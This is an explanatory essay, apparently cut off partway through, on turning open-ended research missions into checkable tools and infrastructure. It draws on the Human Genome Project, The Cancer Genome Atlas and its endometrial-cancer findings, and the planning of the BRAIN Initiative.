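# Recasting open-ended science missions as tool and infrastructure building

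## What it means to give an open-ended goal a deliverable

"Understand the brain" is an open-ended goal because neuroscientists have never agreed on a result that would show the work to be complete. Two of them could review the same decade of findings and disagree about how far the field had come. If the deliverable is a published census of mouse brain cell types, a sponsor can specify how many cells the laboratories must sample, from which regions, by what method and by what date, and an outsider can then check whether the census exists. Large research programmes often announce an open-ended goal and then commit their money to a deliverable like this one. Whether this is a sensible way to pursue the goal or a way of dropping it without saying so depends on what happens after the census is published.

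An open-ended mission is a research goal with no agreed test for when researchers have reached it. Curing cancer is one, and AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is arguably another. A deliverable is a product that a programme specifies clearly enough for outsiders to check whether the programme has delivered it. Recasting an open-ended mission means committing its programme to deliver tools or infrastructure instead of the original goal, or before it.

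The deliverable may be a research tool, which is an instrument, method, reagent or program that lets researchers measure or do something they could not before. It may also be research infrastructure, meaning shared data, software, computing or facilities that somebody keeps running for many users. The two differ mainly in upkeep, the work and money a product needs after its builders finish it. A laboratory can publish a new staining method and move on, whereas a database deteriorates once its funder stops paying people to correct it. The cell census is an atlas, or systematic reference map, which someone must keep hosting after its makers finish it.

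Checking the census of cell types against its specification shows that the laboratories sampled the cells and published the results, but not that they drew the boundaries between types in the right places. Those boundaries depend partly on what neuroscientists want the categories to explain, so part of the original question remains open after the census is finished.

Recasting takes three forms, which differ in what happens to the mission. In a tools-first programme, the sponsor pays for instruments now and plans to use them on the original question later, as the planners of the US BRAIN Initiative did for neuroscience. In a tools-instead programme, the sponsor commits only to the product. A cancer agency might, for example, fund a catalogue of tumour mutations and leave treatments to whoever uses it. A surviving platform comes from a programme that pursued its mission directly and built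 computing and data services along the way. The services continue after the mission ends, as they did after the European Human Brain Project.

A programme that builds tools before attempting discovery is harder to distinguish in practice than on paper from one that builds tools instead, because a plan can promise a discovery phase that has no budget, date or team. Until someone funds that phase, both kinds of programme do the same work.

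### The case for building tools

The plainest argument for recasting is accountability. Three years into a ten-year programme, a government has to decide whether to keep paying. The programme's own scientists will disagree about whether they are any closer to understanding the brain, but much less about whether a microscope reaches its promised resolution. If the programme has a deliverable, reviewers can compare output with schedule and stop a project that has fallen behind.

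A deliverable also lets people who disagree about theory work together. Two neuroscientists may hold incompatible views of how the brain stores memories and still both want an electrode that records from more neurons at once, each expecting the recordings to support their own view. This matters most in a field without an accepted theory, where the sponsor would otherwise have to choose one school of thought to fund without knowing whether it is right.

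Historically, new instruments have often come before discoveries. Freeman Dyson made this argument in a talk honouring George Green, excerpted in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*. He counted seven major revolutions in the past five hundred years driven by new concepts (those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, plus quantum mechanics) and about twenty driven by new tools. His two main examples of such tools were the telescope, which Galileo used to study the sky, and X-ray diffraction, which Crick and Watson relied on to work out the structure of DNA. In his account, a concept-driven revolution explains old things in new ways, while a tool-driven one discovers "new things that have to be explained". Dyson (2012), in *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?*, added the engineering examples of steam engines, which came before thermodynamics, and the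 telegraph and telephone, which came before information theory.

The count is weaker support for recasting than it first appears. Dyson declined to list his twenty revolutions, so nobody can check the tally. More seriously, he started from revolutions and looked back for their causes, which gives some idea of how often a revolution had a new tool behind it. A sponsor deciding whether to fund a tool needs to know how often a new tool leads to a revolution, and working that out would mean also counting the tools that led nowhere. Dyson's history shows that tools can open fields, but it does not show that a programme can order the right tool in advance, since no programme with a scientific mission commissioned either of his prime examples. Spectacle makers had the telescope before astronomers did, and physicists had been using X-ray diffraction for some four decades before it helped to settle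 the structure of DNA.

Sydney Brenner, the molecular biologist, is the other authority usually cited for putting tools first. A saying attributed to him is that progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". In *Life sentences*, Brenner (2002) traced it to his handwritten notes for a talk in Basel on 20 March 1980. In the notes, he wrote that progress depends on "the interplay of techniques, discoveries and new ideas", in decreasing order of importance, but the report of the talk in *Nature* left out the word "interplay". A ranking alone might justify buying the techniques and waiting for the rest to follow, but an interplay requires people with ideas to work alongside the techniques from the start.

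In the same notes, Brenner warned his audience that many young biologists felt some areas of the subject depended more on material resources and logistics than on intellectual ability. When he reprinted the passage in 2002, he added a jibe about large-scale genome sequencing. Université Laval's *Sydney Brenner, l'oeuvre d'une vie* (2009) reported that he was openly ambivalent, because money and machines had made it easy to produce descriptive data about the genome, and people tended to forget that scientists work first of all with their brains and with ideas. His remarks therefore support investing in techniques, but not a programme that stops at developing them.

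### The case against

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science whom Dyson blamed for a generation's neglect of tools, argued by contrast that apparatus yields little to people who do not know what to expect from it. Kuhn (1962) developed this view in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, using cases in which scientists already had the equipment.

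The discovery of oxygen is one example. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both used a standard test for the "goodness of air". They mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left about one volume, and experience had taught chemists that any other gas would leave more. Oxygen also left close to one volume, so both men took it for a form of air. Priestley tried other proportions only much later, partly by accident, and found that with four times as much nitric oxide almost nothing remained. The test was sound for every gas its inventors knew about, but relying on it meant, in effect, assuming that no gas like oxygen existed. On Kuhn's account, Lavoisier got further than Priestley because he already suspected that the accepted theory of combustion was wrong. In 1772 he had deposited a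 sealed note saying he believed that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere.

By the 1890s many European laboratories had cathode-ray equipment, and Kuhn reasoned that a number of experimenters must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. At least one other investigator saw the glow that Wilhelm Roentgen noticed in 1895 but attached no importance to it. Researchers bombarding uranium also missed nuclear fission at first. They chose chemical tests aimed mainly at the heaviest elements, and almost five years of repeated investigation passed before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported, with evident reluctance, that they seemed to have barium. Kuhn made a related argument about measurement in a 1961 paper. Fisher (1997) summarises it in *Kuhn and Measurement* as the claim that scientists often cannot get numbers that agree well with a theory until they know which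 numbers they should get.

Kuhn still did not recommend giving up standard instruments, which he thought would leave science without a workable method. He was also impatient with cruder versions of his own position. According to a review in The Christian Century, when Dyson once argued the case for tools to him in person, Kuhn bellowed that he was not a Kuhnian. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, takes a position between the two. His *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* treats instruments, experiments and theory as partly independent, with none always leading the others. In his 2012 essay, Dyson himself acknowledged that Kuhn's history and Galison's each give part of the picture. For a sponsor, Kuhn's cases imply that choosing a tool already involves a guess about what there is to find, so agreement on tools among rival theorists is less neutral than it looks. They also imply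 that a programme that buys instruments without paying people to investigate odd readings may miss discoveries those instruments make possible, as happened with cathode-ray tubes and X-rays.

A separate objection concerns goal displacement, in which a means becomes the end that an organisation works for. The classic account is a 1940 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). Merton argued that a bureaucracy needs its staff to behave reliably, so it trains them to be devoted to the rules, and instils more devotion than the work strictly needs as a margin of safety. The staff then become loyal to the rules instead of the organisation's aims, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". When an unforeseen case arises, they cannot adapt, and the habits that make the organisation efficient in general make it fail in that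 instance. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. US officials held that Balchen had not met the requirement of five years' continuous residence for citizenship, because he had been away in Antarctica on an American expedition.

Merton was writing about rules, but it seems fair to extend his account to instruments and platforms. *Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton, 1938) had already described groups in which activities "originally conceived as instrumental" become ends in themselves, and building a tool for a mission is an instrumental activity. The pressures he listed also exist in a large technical programme, where staff depend on the organisation for their careers, share an interest in defending it, and resist changes imposed from outside because they take pride in their craft. A team that has spent eight years on a data platform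 has all of these reasons to believe that the mission needs the platform. Merton thought that members of such a group seldom see the problem fully, which suggests giving little weight to a programme's own claims that its tool serves the mission, and more to what independent researchers do with the tool. Yet these researchers may not be so independent. Merton noted that a physicist does not ordinarily own his cyclotron and has to work for an organisation that does, so the priorities of whoever runs the equipment can shape the questions of everyone who needs it.

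The tendency to count what is easy to count makes this worse. Counts of cells sampled, datasets released and users registered are available within a year or two, while measures of progress on the mission come late, if at all. Reviewers who must report annually will ask for the numbers that exist, managers will work to raise them, and after a few cycles the numbers can replace the goal without anyone having decided that they should. People also tend to run instruments because they produce data easily. The science writer Philip Ball, in an essay quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Science is about both ideas and data gathering* (2014), observed that researchers explore what they have the means to explore and plan their questions accordingly. He criticized the idea that data are worth collecting simply because the instruments exist.

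### Four links between a tool and a mission

A tool serves a mission as planned only if the programme delivers it, researchers use it, their use yields findings, and the findings advance the mission. Each step needs its own evidence. Comparing the product with its specification shows whether the programme delivered it. The evidence of use is that people outside the building team chose the tool for their own work; registrations and downloads are weak evidence because they take almost no effort. The evidence for findings is results that researchers could not readily have obtained without the tool, which is a stricter requirement than papers that cite it. The mission is open-ended because it has no ready test, so the best substitute is probably to ask whether the findings settled a question that the programme's founders named at the outset, or changed what scientists or doctors do.

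The links combine as a product of probabilities:

P(mission advanced through the tool) = P(delivered) × P(used, if delivered) × P(findings, if used) × P(mission advanced, if findings)

Every factor after P(delivered) is conditional on the step before it, so the formula holds even if the steps are not independent. No factor can exceed one, so the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. An excellent tool that nobody adopts therefore contributes nothing by this route, even if it was delivered on schedule.

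The formula also shows why successful delivery is weak evidence that the mission will succeed. When reviewers learn that the tool was delivered as specified, they should replace P(delivered) with one, which is the same as dividing the whole product by P(delivered). If delivery was nearly certain beforehand, this changes the result very little. Sponsors tend to choose deliverables because a competent team can be expected to complete them, so completion should usually have little effect on reviewers' estimates. If the tool is never delivered, however, the mission cannot succeed by this route.

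Efforts to strengthen one link can weaken another. A team anxious to deliver will specify something close to what it can already make, which may give researchers little they don't already have. The disagreement between Dyson and Kuhn also looks smaller once we see that their examples concern different links. Dyson's concern delivery, because nobody could try to explain Jupiter's moons until a telescope had revealed them. Kuhn's concern the step from use to findings, because laboratories used working cathode-ray tubes for years without discovering X-rays. Both can be right about the same history, and a programme can fail at either link.

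The product leaves out a good deal, most obviously the uses that nobody planned. Dyson (1997) recalled in *Excerpt from Imagined Worlds* that John von Neumann's computer at Princeton worked on weather prediction by day and hydrogen bombs by night, and that twenty years later people were using computers for a huge variety of purposes. Judging the machine by its contribution to weather forecasting would miss most of its importance. Dyson also described the IBM laboratory at Rüschlikon, near Zurich, where managers gave talented scientists excellent equipment and let them play with it. The laboratory produced the scanning tunnelling microscope and high-temperature superconductors, and he called its major discoveries "unexpected and unplanned". Unplanned benefits are real, but a programme that may claim them in advance can use them to excuse anything. A fair assessment would credit the ones that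 somebody can name and record them separately from progress on the mission.

Other omissions have the opposite effect and make the formula overstate a programme's value. It treats each link as either happening or not, although tools can arrive late or half-finished, and use can decline when the money for upkeep runs out. It has no term for harm, such as a popular instrument drawing a field towards the questions it happens to suit. It also omits what would have happened without the programme. Researchers might have built a similar tool anyway, or the same money might have gone to small groups working on the mission directly, so a programme with four sound links could still have been a worse use of the money.

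## The human genome sequence and the cancer atlas

In March 1986 Renato Dulbecco proposed in a two-page *Science* article, *A Turning Point in Cancer Research*, that cancer researchers should sequence a whole genome instead of hunting for cancer genes one at a time. Dulbecco, a Nobel laureate, had spent much of his career on tumour viruses, which were convenient to study because they have few genes. Viruses had led biologists to oncogenes, genes that help turn a healthy cell cancerous, but had revealed much less about progression, the series of changes through which a tumour becomes malignant. Dulbecco thought progression was probably the most important phase of the disease, and the least understood.

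Dulbecco expected that, with the full sequence, laboratories could make a probe for every gene and use the probes to see which genes were active in individual cells. This would help to identify the genes involved in cancer progression, which might lead to new treatments. He also raised the possibility of a general cure, though only "if progression has common features in all cancers". Whether it does depends on the biology of tumours, and sequencing could only help to test it.

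Dulbecco proposed building the tool first, but he had a purpose in mind for it. Looking back in Scientific American's *From Genome to Cancer*, he described finding the genes involved in cancer as one of his overriding goals. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the US Department of Energy (DOE) hoped the genome would help to detect mutations caused by nuclear radiation, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Britain's Wellcome Trust wanted to advance medicine. They could all agree to sequence the genome without agreeing on what it was for, so finishing the sequence would not commit anyone to Dulbecco's later steps.

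### What made the genome checkable

The human genome has about three billion letters, or bases, so the laboratories could state their progress as a fraction of a known total. In their first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the sponsors, NIH and DOE, committed only to mapping the genome, cutting the cost of sequencing to $0.50 per base, and sequencing 10 million bases of human DNA along the way, about a third of one per cent of the total. They expected the full project to cost about $200 million a year for about 15 years.

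The agencies revised the plan in 1993, after unexpectedly fast progress, and again in 1998, when the laboratories had finished only about 6 per cent of the human sequence. For most of the project's life, then, reviewers had little of the final product to inspect. They could still check whether the maps were filling in and whether sequencing was getting cheaper, and the rest of the plan depended on both. DOE's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals* gives the goals and the results, including these:

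| Area | Goal | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | Resolution of 2 to 5 centimorgans (a unit of genetic distance) | 1 centimorgan | September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 landmarks | 52,000 | October 1998 |
| Capacity and cost | 500 million bases a year at under $0.25 each | Over 1,400 million a year at under $0.09 each | November 2002 |
| Human variation | 100,000 mapped single-letter variants | 3.7 million | February 2003 |
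| Human sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part, 99.99% accurate | 99% of that part, equally accurate | April 2003 |

One of the project's vaguest goals was for functional analysis, the study of what genes do. The goal was only to develop technologies that work on the scale of a genome, even though this part of the project came closest to explaining disease.

At a meeting in Bermuda in 1997, the project's lead scientists agreed that finished sequence should have no gaps and fewer than one error per 10,000 bases. The laboratories finished more than 2.8 billion bases, but for several years researchers had independently verified fewer than five million of them. NHGRI therefore commissioned an audit from the Stanford Human Genome Center. For *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence*, Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues resequenced 197 cloned stretches of DNA from seven sequencing centres,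 about 34 million bases in all. They combined the new data with the old and compared the corrected version of each stretch with what the centre had submitted. They found 636 wrong bases, about one in 54,000, and 13 larger errors, each affecting at least 50 consecutive bases. After weighting the centres by how much sequence each had contributed, they estimated about nine wrong bases per million, roughly a tenth of the maximum the standard allowed.

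Schmutz and colleagues also described the limits of their result. They had sampled the centres' work from 2001 and the first half of 2002, and thought that earlier and later work might contain more errors. Their full method covered centres responsible for 55 per cent of the sequence. Another 39 per cent had only a computational check, and nobody surveyed the remaining 6 per cent. Stanford was itself a contributor, although it exchanged clones with the Sanger Institute in Britain so that each could check the other's work. Few research programmes have had their results tested this thoroughly, and the test was possible because the sponsors had set a numerical standard for accuracy in advance.

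At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, the consortium sequencing the human genome agreed to release every assembled stretch of 2,000 bases or more to the public automatically and rapidly. Researchers outside the consortium could therefore start work on a gene years before the genome was complete, and the labs that produced the sequence had no period of exclusive use.

NHGRI's press release *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (14 April 2003) announced that the project had achieved all its goals. The project had cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than the roughly $3 billion Congress had been told to expect, and had finished more than two years early. Planners of later programmes, including the US BRAIN Initiative, cited it as a model.

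The announcement was accurate, but only because of how the consortium had defined "finished". The definition allowed gaps wherever the technology of the day could not resolve the sequence reliably, and the target covered only the part of the genome that contains most of the genes. It excluded long, repetitive regions, including the centromeres, where the two copies of a duplicated chromosome join. *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004) counted 341 gaps. NHGRI expected closing the gaps to take new technologies and individual research projects instead of more industrial-scale sequencing.

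Filling in the missing 8 per cent of the human genome took 19 years. In *The complete sequence of a human genome*, Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) presented a gapless sequence of 3.055 billion bases covering every chromosome except the Y. They combined one technology that reads very long stretches of DNA with another that reads shorter stretches more accurately. They used an unusual cell line whose two sets of chromosomes are nearly identical, so they did not have to work out which set a fragment came from. The new regions added 1,956 predicted genes, of which 99 probably code for proteins. The project had therefore been broadly right to expect few protein-coding genes there, but for two decades researchers who relied on the reference could not study those regions properly. Curators also had to maintain the reference throughout, issuing a major release in 2013 and still patching it in 2019.

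People clearly used the sequence. NHGRI reported that scientists knew of fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 by 2003. These figures come from the project's sponsor, and some of the increase would presumably have happened anyway, since laboratories were already looking for such genes. The number of genes is a more secure finding. In 1990 NIH and DOE expected about 100,000, whereas Nurk and colleagues predicted 19,969 that code for proteins. However, one reference genome could not show which changes matter in cancer, so researchers also had to sequence tumours.

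### From one genome to thousands of tumours

In February 2005 a working group of the National Cancer Advisory Board recommended a "Human Cancer Genome Project". According to the National Cancer Institute's *TCGA Timeline and Milestones*, the project aimed to understand comprehensively the genomic changes behind all major cancers. NIH launched it that December as The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), with a three-year pilot that began work in 2006. The National Cancer Institute and NHGRI contributed $50 million each. The pilot covered brain, lung and ovarian cancer and was meant to test whether a full catalogue was feasible. The American Association for Cancer Research's *The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) Inception and Development Timeline* (2020) puts assembling high-quality samples first among the pilot's goals.

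Hospitals supplied tumour tissue together with normal tissue or blood from the same patient. Everyone's inherited DNA differs from the reference genome in millions of harmless ways, so researchers needed the normal sample to identify the changes that had arisen in the tumour. Several centres then measured which genes were active, which stretches of DNA the tumour had gained or lost, and where chemical tags on the DNA had changed. According to the encyclopaedia entry *The Cancer Genome Atlas*, after the pilot the programme sequenced the protein-coding part of the genome in every case but the whole genome in only about a tenth of them.

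The programme ended in 2018. By then it had analysed more than 20,000 tumour and matched normal samples from 33 types of cancer and produced over 2.5 petabytes of data, which remain public, according to the National Cancer Institute's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)*. Technology Networks' *$300 Million Cancer Atlas Exposes Tumor Genomes* reported that the closing analysis, a set of 27 papers called the PanCancer Atlas, drew on more than 10,000 tumours. The programme cost over $300 million in total.

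NHGRI judged the programme hugely successful, partly because it had aimed for 20 to 25 cancer types and exceeded that number. Yet the atlas was harder to specify than the genome. AACR describes the ambition as a complete catalogue of the genetic alterations in cancer, which has no known length because any new patient may have a mutation that nobody has recorded. The Cancer Genome Atlas' *Program Overview* put the number of cancers at 200 or more, with many further subtypes. The target of 20 to 25 types was therefore a decision about where to stop. Meeting it showed that the programme could collect and analyse tumours on a large scale, but not how much of the catalogue was still missing.

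### "Hypotheses first"

Critics had attacked the genome project's cost well before the atlas existed. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who directed the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, feared that it would take so much money and talent that smaller biology projects would dry up, as had happened with the shuttle in the US space programme. Time's *The Gene Hunt* quoted him as saying in 1986 that he shivered at the thought of the idea gaining momentum. In February 1988 a National Research Council committee called for the project to go ahead with additional money, so that it would not draw on existing biomedical research. Baltimore was still urging caution that month, according to The Scientist's *NAS Report*. Time reported that he later supported the project because he approved of how it had evolved.

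The geneticist George Miklos had a more specific objection to the atlas. In a 2005 commentary in *Nature Biotechnology*, he called the proposed Human Cancer Genome Project "one more misstep in the war on cancer". Metastases, the secondary tumours that form when cancer spreads, cause most cancer deaths, and he doubted that cataloguing mutations in primary tumours would do much to prevent those deaths. He also stressed how much the cells of a single tumour differ from one another. Dulbecco had raised the same difficulty in 1986, but as a reason to begin with the genome. Miklos described the design largely accurately, since the tumours that TCGA collected were overwhelmingly primary.

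Robert Weinberg, a biologist at the Whitehead Institute who helped discover the first human oncogene, made the best-known case for putting hypotheses first. In a 2010 essay in *Nature*, he argued that genomic studies of cancer had produced little for the time and money spent on them. He preferred the older method, in which a small laboratory proposes a mechanism and tests it by experiment, and he worried that large data projects were undermining that method and the training of young scientists. Todd Golub of the Broad Institute replied in the same issue, under the heading "Data first", that large surveys carried out without a favoured theory were taking cancer treatment in directions nobody could have predicted.

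Weinberg and Golub disagreed mainly about whether biologists knew enough to choose which genes to test. Dulbecco had given one reason to think they did not, arguing that if the important genes differ between cancers of different organs, looking for them piecemeal will itself require a vast investment. Kuhn argued that several experimenters must have produced X-rays before Roentgen noticed them. This gives Weinberg some support, because a large dataset is likewise of little use to people who don't recognise what is odd in it. Weinberg's concern about small laboratories is harder to answer with results, because an atlas could produce important findings and still have displaced too many other experiments.

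### One finding, from atlas to clinic

TCGA's study of endometrial cancer, which begins in the lining of the womb, shows what a success looks like and how much work it took after the atlas had delivered its data. For decades doctors had sorted these tumours mainly by their appearance under a microscope. In 2013 the TCGA researchers analysed 373 of them and found four molecular classes:

- In the first class, the tumour has a mutation in *POLE*, a gene for an enzyme that copies DNA and corrects its own mistakes. With the correction faulty, the cells build up enormous numbers of mutations.
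- Tumours with defective mismatch repair lack a different system for correcting copying errors and also have many mutations.
- "Copy-number high" tumours have gained or lost many stretches of DNA and usually have a damaged *TP53*, a gene that normally restrains cell division.
- The largest class has none of these features.

The classes often cut across the categories pathologists had defined by eye. Hospitals could not simply adopt TCGA's method because it required fresh tissue and a complex, costly analysis, according to *Drug discovery in advanced and recurrent endometrial cancer*. Researchers developed a cheaper test called ProMisE, which works on the preserved tissue hospitals already keep. Laboratories stain the sample for the p53 and mismatch-repair proteins and sequence only the relevant part of *POLE*. *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* reports that ProMisE usually gave the same class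 for a biopsy as for the tumour removed later, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Most patients who benefit from the atlas in this way never have the kind of analysis TCGA performed.

Researchers next showed that the classes predicted patients' outcomes. They took tumour samples from 423 women in PORTEC-3, a trial of treatment for high-risk endometrial cancer, and assigned each to a class. *Endocrine Therapy for Endometrial Carcinoma* reports that after five years, 98 per cent of the women with *POLE* mutations were alive without a recurrence, compared with 48 per cent of those with abnormal p53. *Beyond Molecular Classification* cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies and 3,092 patients with high-grade tumours, which would ordinarily be a cause for concern. Patients with *POLE* mutations died at about a third of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.36, 95% confidence interval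 0.26 to 0.50).

This changed what doctors are advised to do. In 2023 the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO) added the classes to its staging system, which describes how advanced a cancer is. A *POLE*-mutated tumour that would otherwise be stage I or II now goes into a special low-risk category, however aggressive it looks. The 2025 European guidelines recommend no treatment after surgery for these patients. *Integrated Molecular Classification of Endometrial Cancer*, a 2026 systematic review, found that knowing the class changes the assigned risk group for 6 to 33 per cent of patients. *Impact of the FIGO 2023 Staging System on the Adjuvant Treatment* restaged 211 women under the new rules and found that early-stage patients would be 16 per cent less likely to receive treatment after surgery.

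This case meets the test of changing what doctors do, because many women can now avoid radiotherapy or chemotherapy that they probably did not need. That is still some way from a cure. *POLE*-mutated tumours account for about 9 per cent of cases, and most of those patients would have done well anyway. The review also reports that many hospitals have trouble getting access to *POLE* sequencing. The case does little to answer Miklos, because the firm advice applies to cancers that have not spread far. For more advanced *POLE*-mutated disease, the European guidelines make no firm recommendation because there are too few data.

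The endometrial study came three years after Weinberg complained in 2010 that there was little to show, and FIGO's revision came five years after the programme closed in 2018. A reviewer at either date would have missed the benefit. This is a reason to be patient with other atlases, but not to expect that most of them will produce a similar result.

### How many patients benefit

One measure of how much the approach has helped cancer patients in general is the share who get better on a drug chosen because of a mutation in their tumour. A single finding picked because it succeeded cannot show this. *The patient journey and guideline-concordant care in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate that the share of patients benefiting from such treatment rose from 0.7 per cent in 2006 to 4.9 per cent in 2018. It also cites a more recent meta-analysis of about 55,000 tumours, in which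 15 per cent of patients received a treatment matched to their tumour's genome and a quarter of those responded, or a little under 4 per cent of everyone tested.

The number of patients shrinks at each step from testing to benefit. *Assessing the Impact of Comprehensive Genomic Profiling on Therapeutic Selection*, published in 2026, followed 205 people with advanced cancer at ten Portuguese sites. Testing found that 104 of them had a mutation doctors could in principle act on, and it guided treatment for 50. In 30, or 14.6 per cent of all those enrolled, the disease was under control 16 weeks later. That figure is higher than 4 per cent partly because disease control is easier to achieve than a response, since it includes tumours that merely stop growing. It also doesn't measure how the same patients would have done on standard drugs. A smaller 2026 study in a poorer setting, *Next-Generation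 Sequencing (NGS) Utility in Advanced Solid Tumors*, found that 18 of 93 patients received a matched treatment and that eight went more than six months without their disease progressing.

Many patients with a suitable mutation never receive the matching drug. The 2025 review *Utility of Germline, Somatic and ctDNA Testing in Adults With Cancer* reports that on average between 33 and 45 per cent receive it, mostly through clinical trials. Better access would help, but the response rates suggest it would not be enough. *Cancer complexity*, a 2025 critique of research strategy, points out that older chemotherapy still cures more people than modern targeted drugs do, though it acknowledges spectacular advances in melanoma and blood cancers.

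These percentages overstate the atlas's contribution where researchers had found the mutation, or companies had developed the drug, before TCGA began. They also leave out some of its clearest beneficiaries. For example, a woman with an early *POLE*-mutated tumour who is spared chemotherapy after surgery has benefited from genomic research, but she does not appear in any count of patients who responded to a matched drug.

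## The BRAIN 2025 plan: tools first, discovery second

President Barack Obama launched the BRAIN (Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) Initiative, a US federal research programme, in April 2013. NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014), written by a working group of scientists, set out a ten-year plan for the programme, with about five years mainly for developing tools and another five mainly for using them to study the brain. The plan grew out of the Brain Activity Map, a narrower proposal to record every signal from every neuron in a circuit.

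### Every spike from every neuron

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In September 2011, at a meeting at Chicheley Hall in England, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste said that researchers should develop tools to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit, a group of connected neurons that work together. Yuste (2017), in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, recalled that several people objected that this was impossible, would cost too much, or would produce more data than anyone could handle. George Church, a pioneer of the Human Genome Project, replied that critics had said the same about the genome. Church, Yuste and three others stayed behind after the session and circulated a rough draft of a proposal that evening.

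Yuste wanted the tool for a theoretical reason. He had come to believe that the brain computes through the joint activity of many neurons, so nobody could work out what a circuit was doing by studying one cell at a time. He compared the older method to watching television one pixel at a time, an image he credited to Francis Crick. As Kuhn pointed out, choosing an instrument involves a guess about what there is to find. Yuste accepted this, writing in 2017 that his ideas might be "just plain wrong" and that circuits might work in some other way.

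The proposal became more modest as it developed. In *The Whole Brain Activity Map*, written soon after the meeting, Alivisatos, Church and colleagues ultimately aimed to map activity throughout the human brain. The best methods at the time could follow up to 1,000 neurons at once, in tissue no more than half a millimetre thick. The following year, in *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics*, Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues (2012) proposed a full record of activity across complete circuits. In March 2013, Alivisatos (2013) and ten co-authors, writing in *Science*, called the project "essentially a technology-building research program" and mentioned whole brains only as an eventual possibility.

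The *Science* article set out three goals: to record from most or all of the neurons in a circuit, to control each of them individually, and to understand how the circuit works. It projected that researchers would monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years and at least ten times as many by year ten, and would observe a million by year 15. A million neurons would cover the whole brain of a zebrafish or several areas of a mouse's cortex, but only about 1 per cent of a mouse's brain and 0.001 per cent of a human's. The article gave no number for the goal of understanding the circuit.

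In Scientific American's *What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal*, a neuroscientist already working on a competing project to map the circuits of the mouse brain called the goal of recording every spike conceptually incoherent. Spikes depend on what an animal senses as well as on its brain, so researchers could not interpret a complete record of them without also recording every stimulus and everything the animal did. They would then have to repeat this endlessly, because every other animal would have had different experiences. Neuroscientists want to know how a brain would respond in any circumstances, and they cannot learn that from one history of spikes. Similarly, a tape recorder can play back everything a person has said in English without any knowledge of the language. The critic argued that the laws of a network come from its wiring and the physiology of its cells, and that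 the proposal had neglected both.

The same critic argued that the proposers' appeal to collective behaviour weakened their own case. Physicists first discovered and described phenomena such as superconductivity on a large scale, and later worked out what the particles were doing. Most of the microscopic detail proved not to matter. The critic added that laboratories had spent two decades recording from dozens or hundreds of neurons at once without gaining any tremendous new insight.

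The comparison with physics is limited because neurons in a circuit can have specialised roles, unlike the interchangeable molecules in a gas, so averaging over them might lose important information. The tape-recorder argument is good against recording alone, but the proposers also wanted to control neurons. A researcher who can make chosen cells fire can test conditions that the animal would not have produced by itself. The critic seems to have been right about wiring, which the government's planners later made a separate goal.

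Other critics asked what the project would include and deliver. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Weigh In on Obama's BRAIN Initiative*, R. Douglas Fields, a neuroscientist at NIH, complained that the mappers apparently meant to leave out glia, the non-neuronal cells that help to regulate communication between neurons. BioCentury's *Big brain science* contrasted the relatively well-defined genome with a project whose outcome was unclear. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist and veteran of federal nanotechnology programmes, spoke at a planning meeting where neuroscientists had spent the morning listing the research they would like to do. He told them that almost every scientist he had asked was against the idea. According to Scientific American's *Harvard's Whitesides Gives Brilliant Critique of Mammoth U.S. Brain Project*, he urged the planners to set milestones they could show to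 outsiders, because promising a theory of mind in 100 years, with nothing to show in between, would not persuade anyone.

### From the White House to a working group

The proposers had sent their draft to the White House's science office right after the Chicheley meeting. Tom Kalil, an official there and the son of two neuroscientists, took it up. At a meeting in August 2012, as Yuste remembered it, Kalil asked why nobody could cure schizophrenia, what neuroscientists needed, and whether those present might go down in history as the generation that "solved the brain". The scientists responded to this very open-ended mission by proposing a set of instruments.

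Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative on 2 April 2013 and gave its purposes as understanding the mind, curing brain diseases and creating economic opportunities. He sought $100 million for the first year, according to *BRAIN Initiative Research Priorities in FY2014* (2013). Francis Collins, the director of NIH, assigned the planning to a working group of 15 scientists led by Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford.

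Yuste wrote that there was no conflict of interest because none of the originators had any further part in the planning. That is true of the five who wrote the first draft, but three members of the working group (Karl Deisseroth, John Donoghue and Terrence Sejnowski) had co-authored the *Science* article only weeks before the announcement. The group also consulted widely outside its membership. It held four workshops in the summer of 2013, published an interim report that September, and took advice from scientific and clinical societies before issuing the final plan on 5 June 2014.

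### Seven goals in two phases

The working group kept the proposers' emphasis on circuits because it saw a gap there. Researchers could study single neurons in fine detail, or large regions of the brain coarsely, but had trouble with the thousands or millions of neurons that make up a working circuit. The group set seven goals:

1. *Discovering diversity:* take a census of the brain's cell types, including glia, and find ways to reach each type in a living brain.
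2. *Maps at multiple scales:* chart the brain's connections, from single synapses (the junctions between neurons) up to the whole organ.
3. *The brain in action:* monitor the activity of large numbers of neurons.
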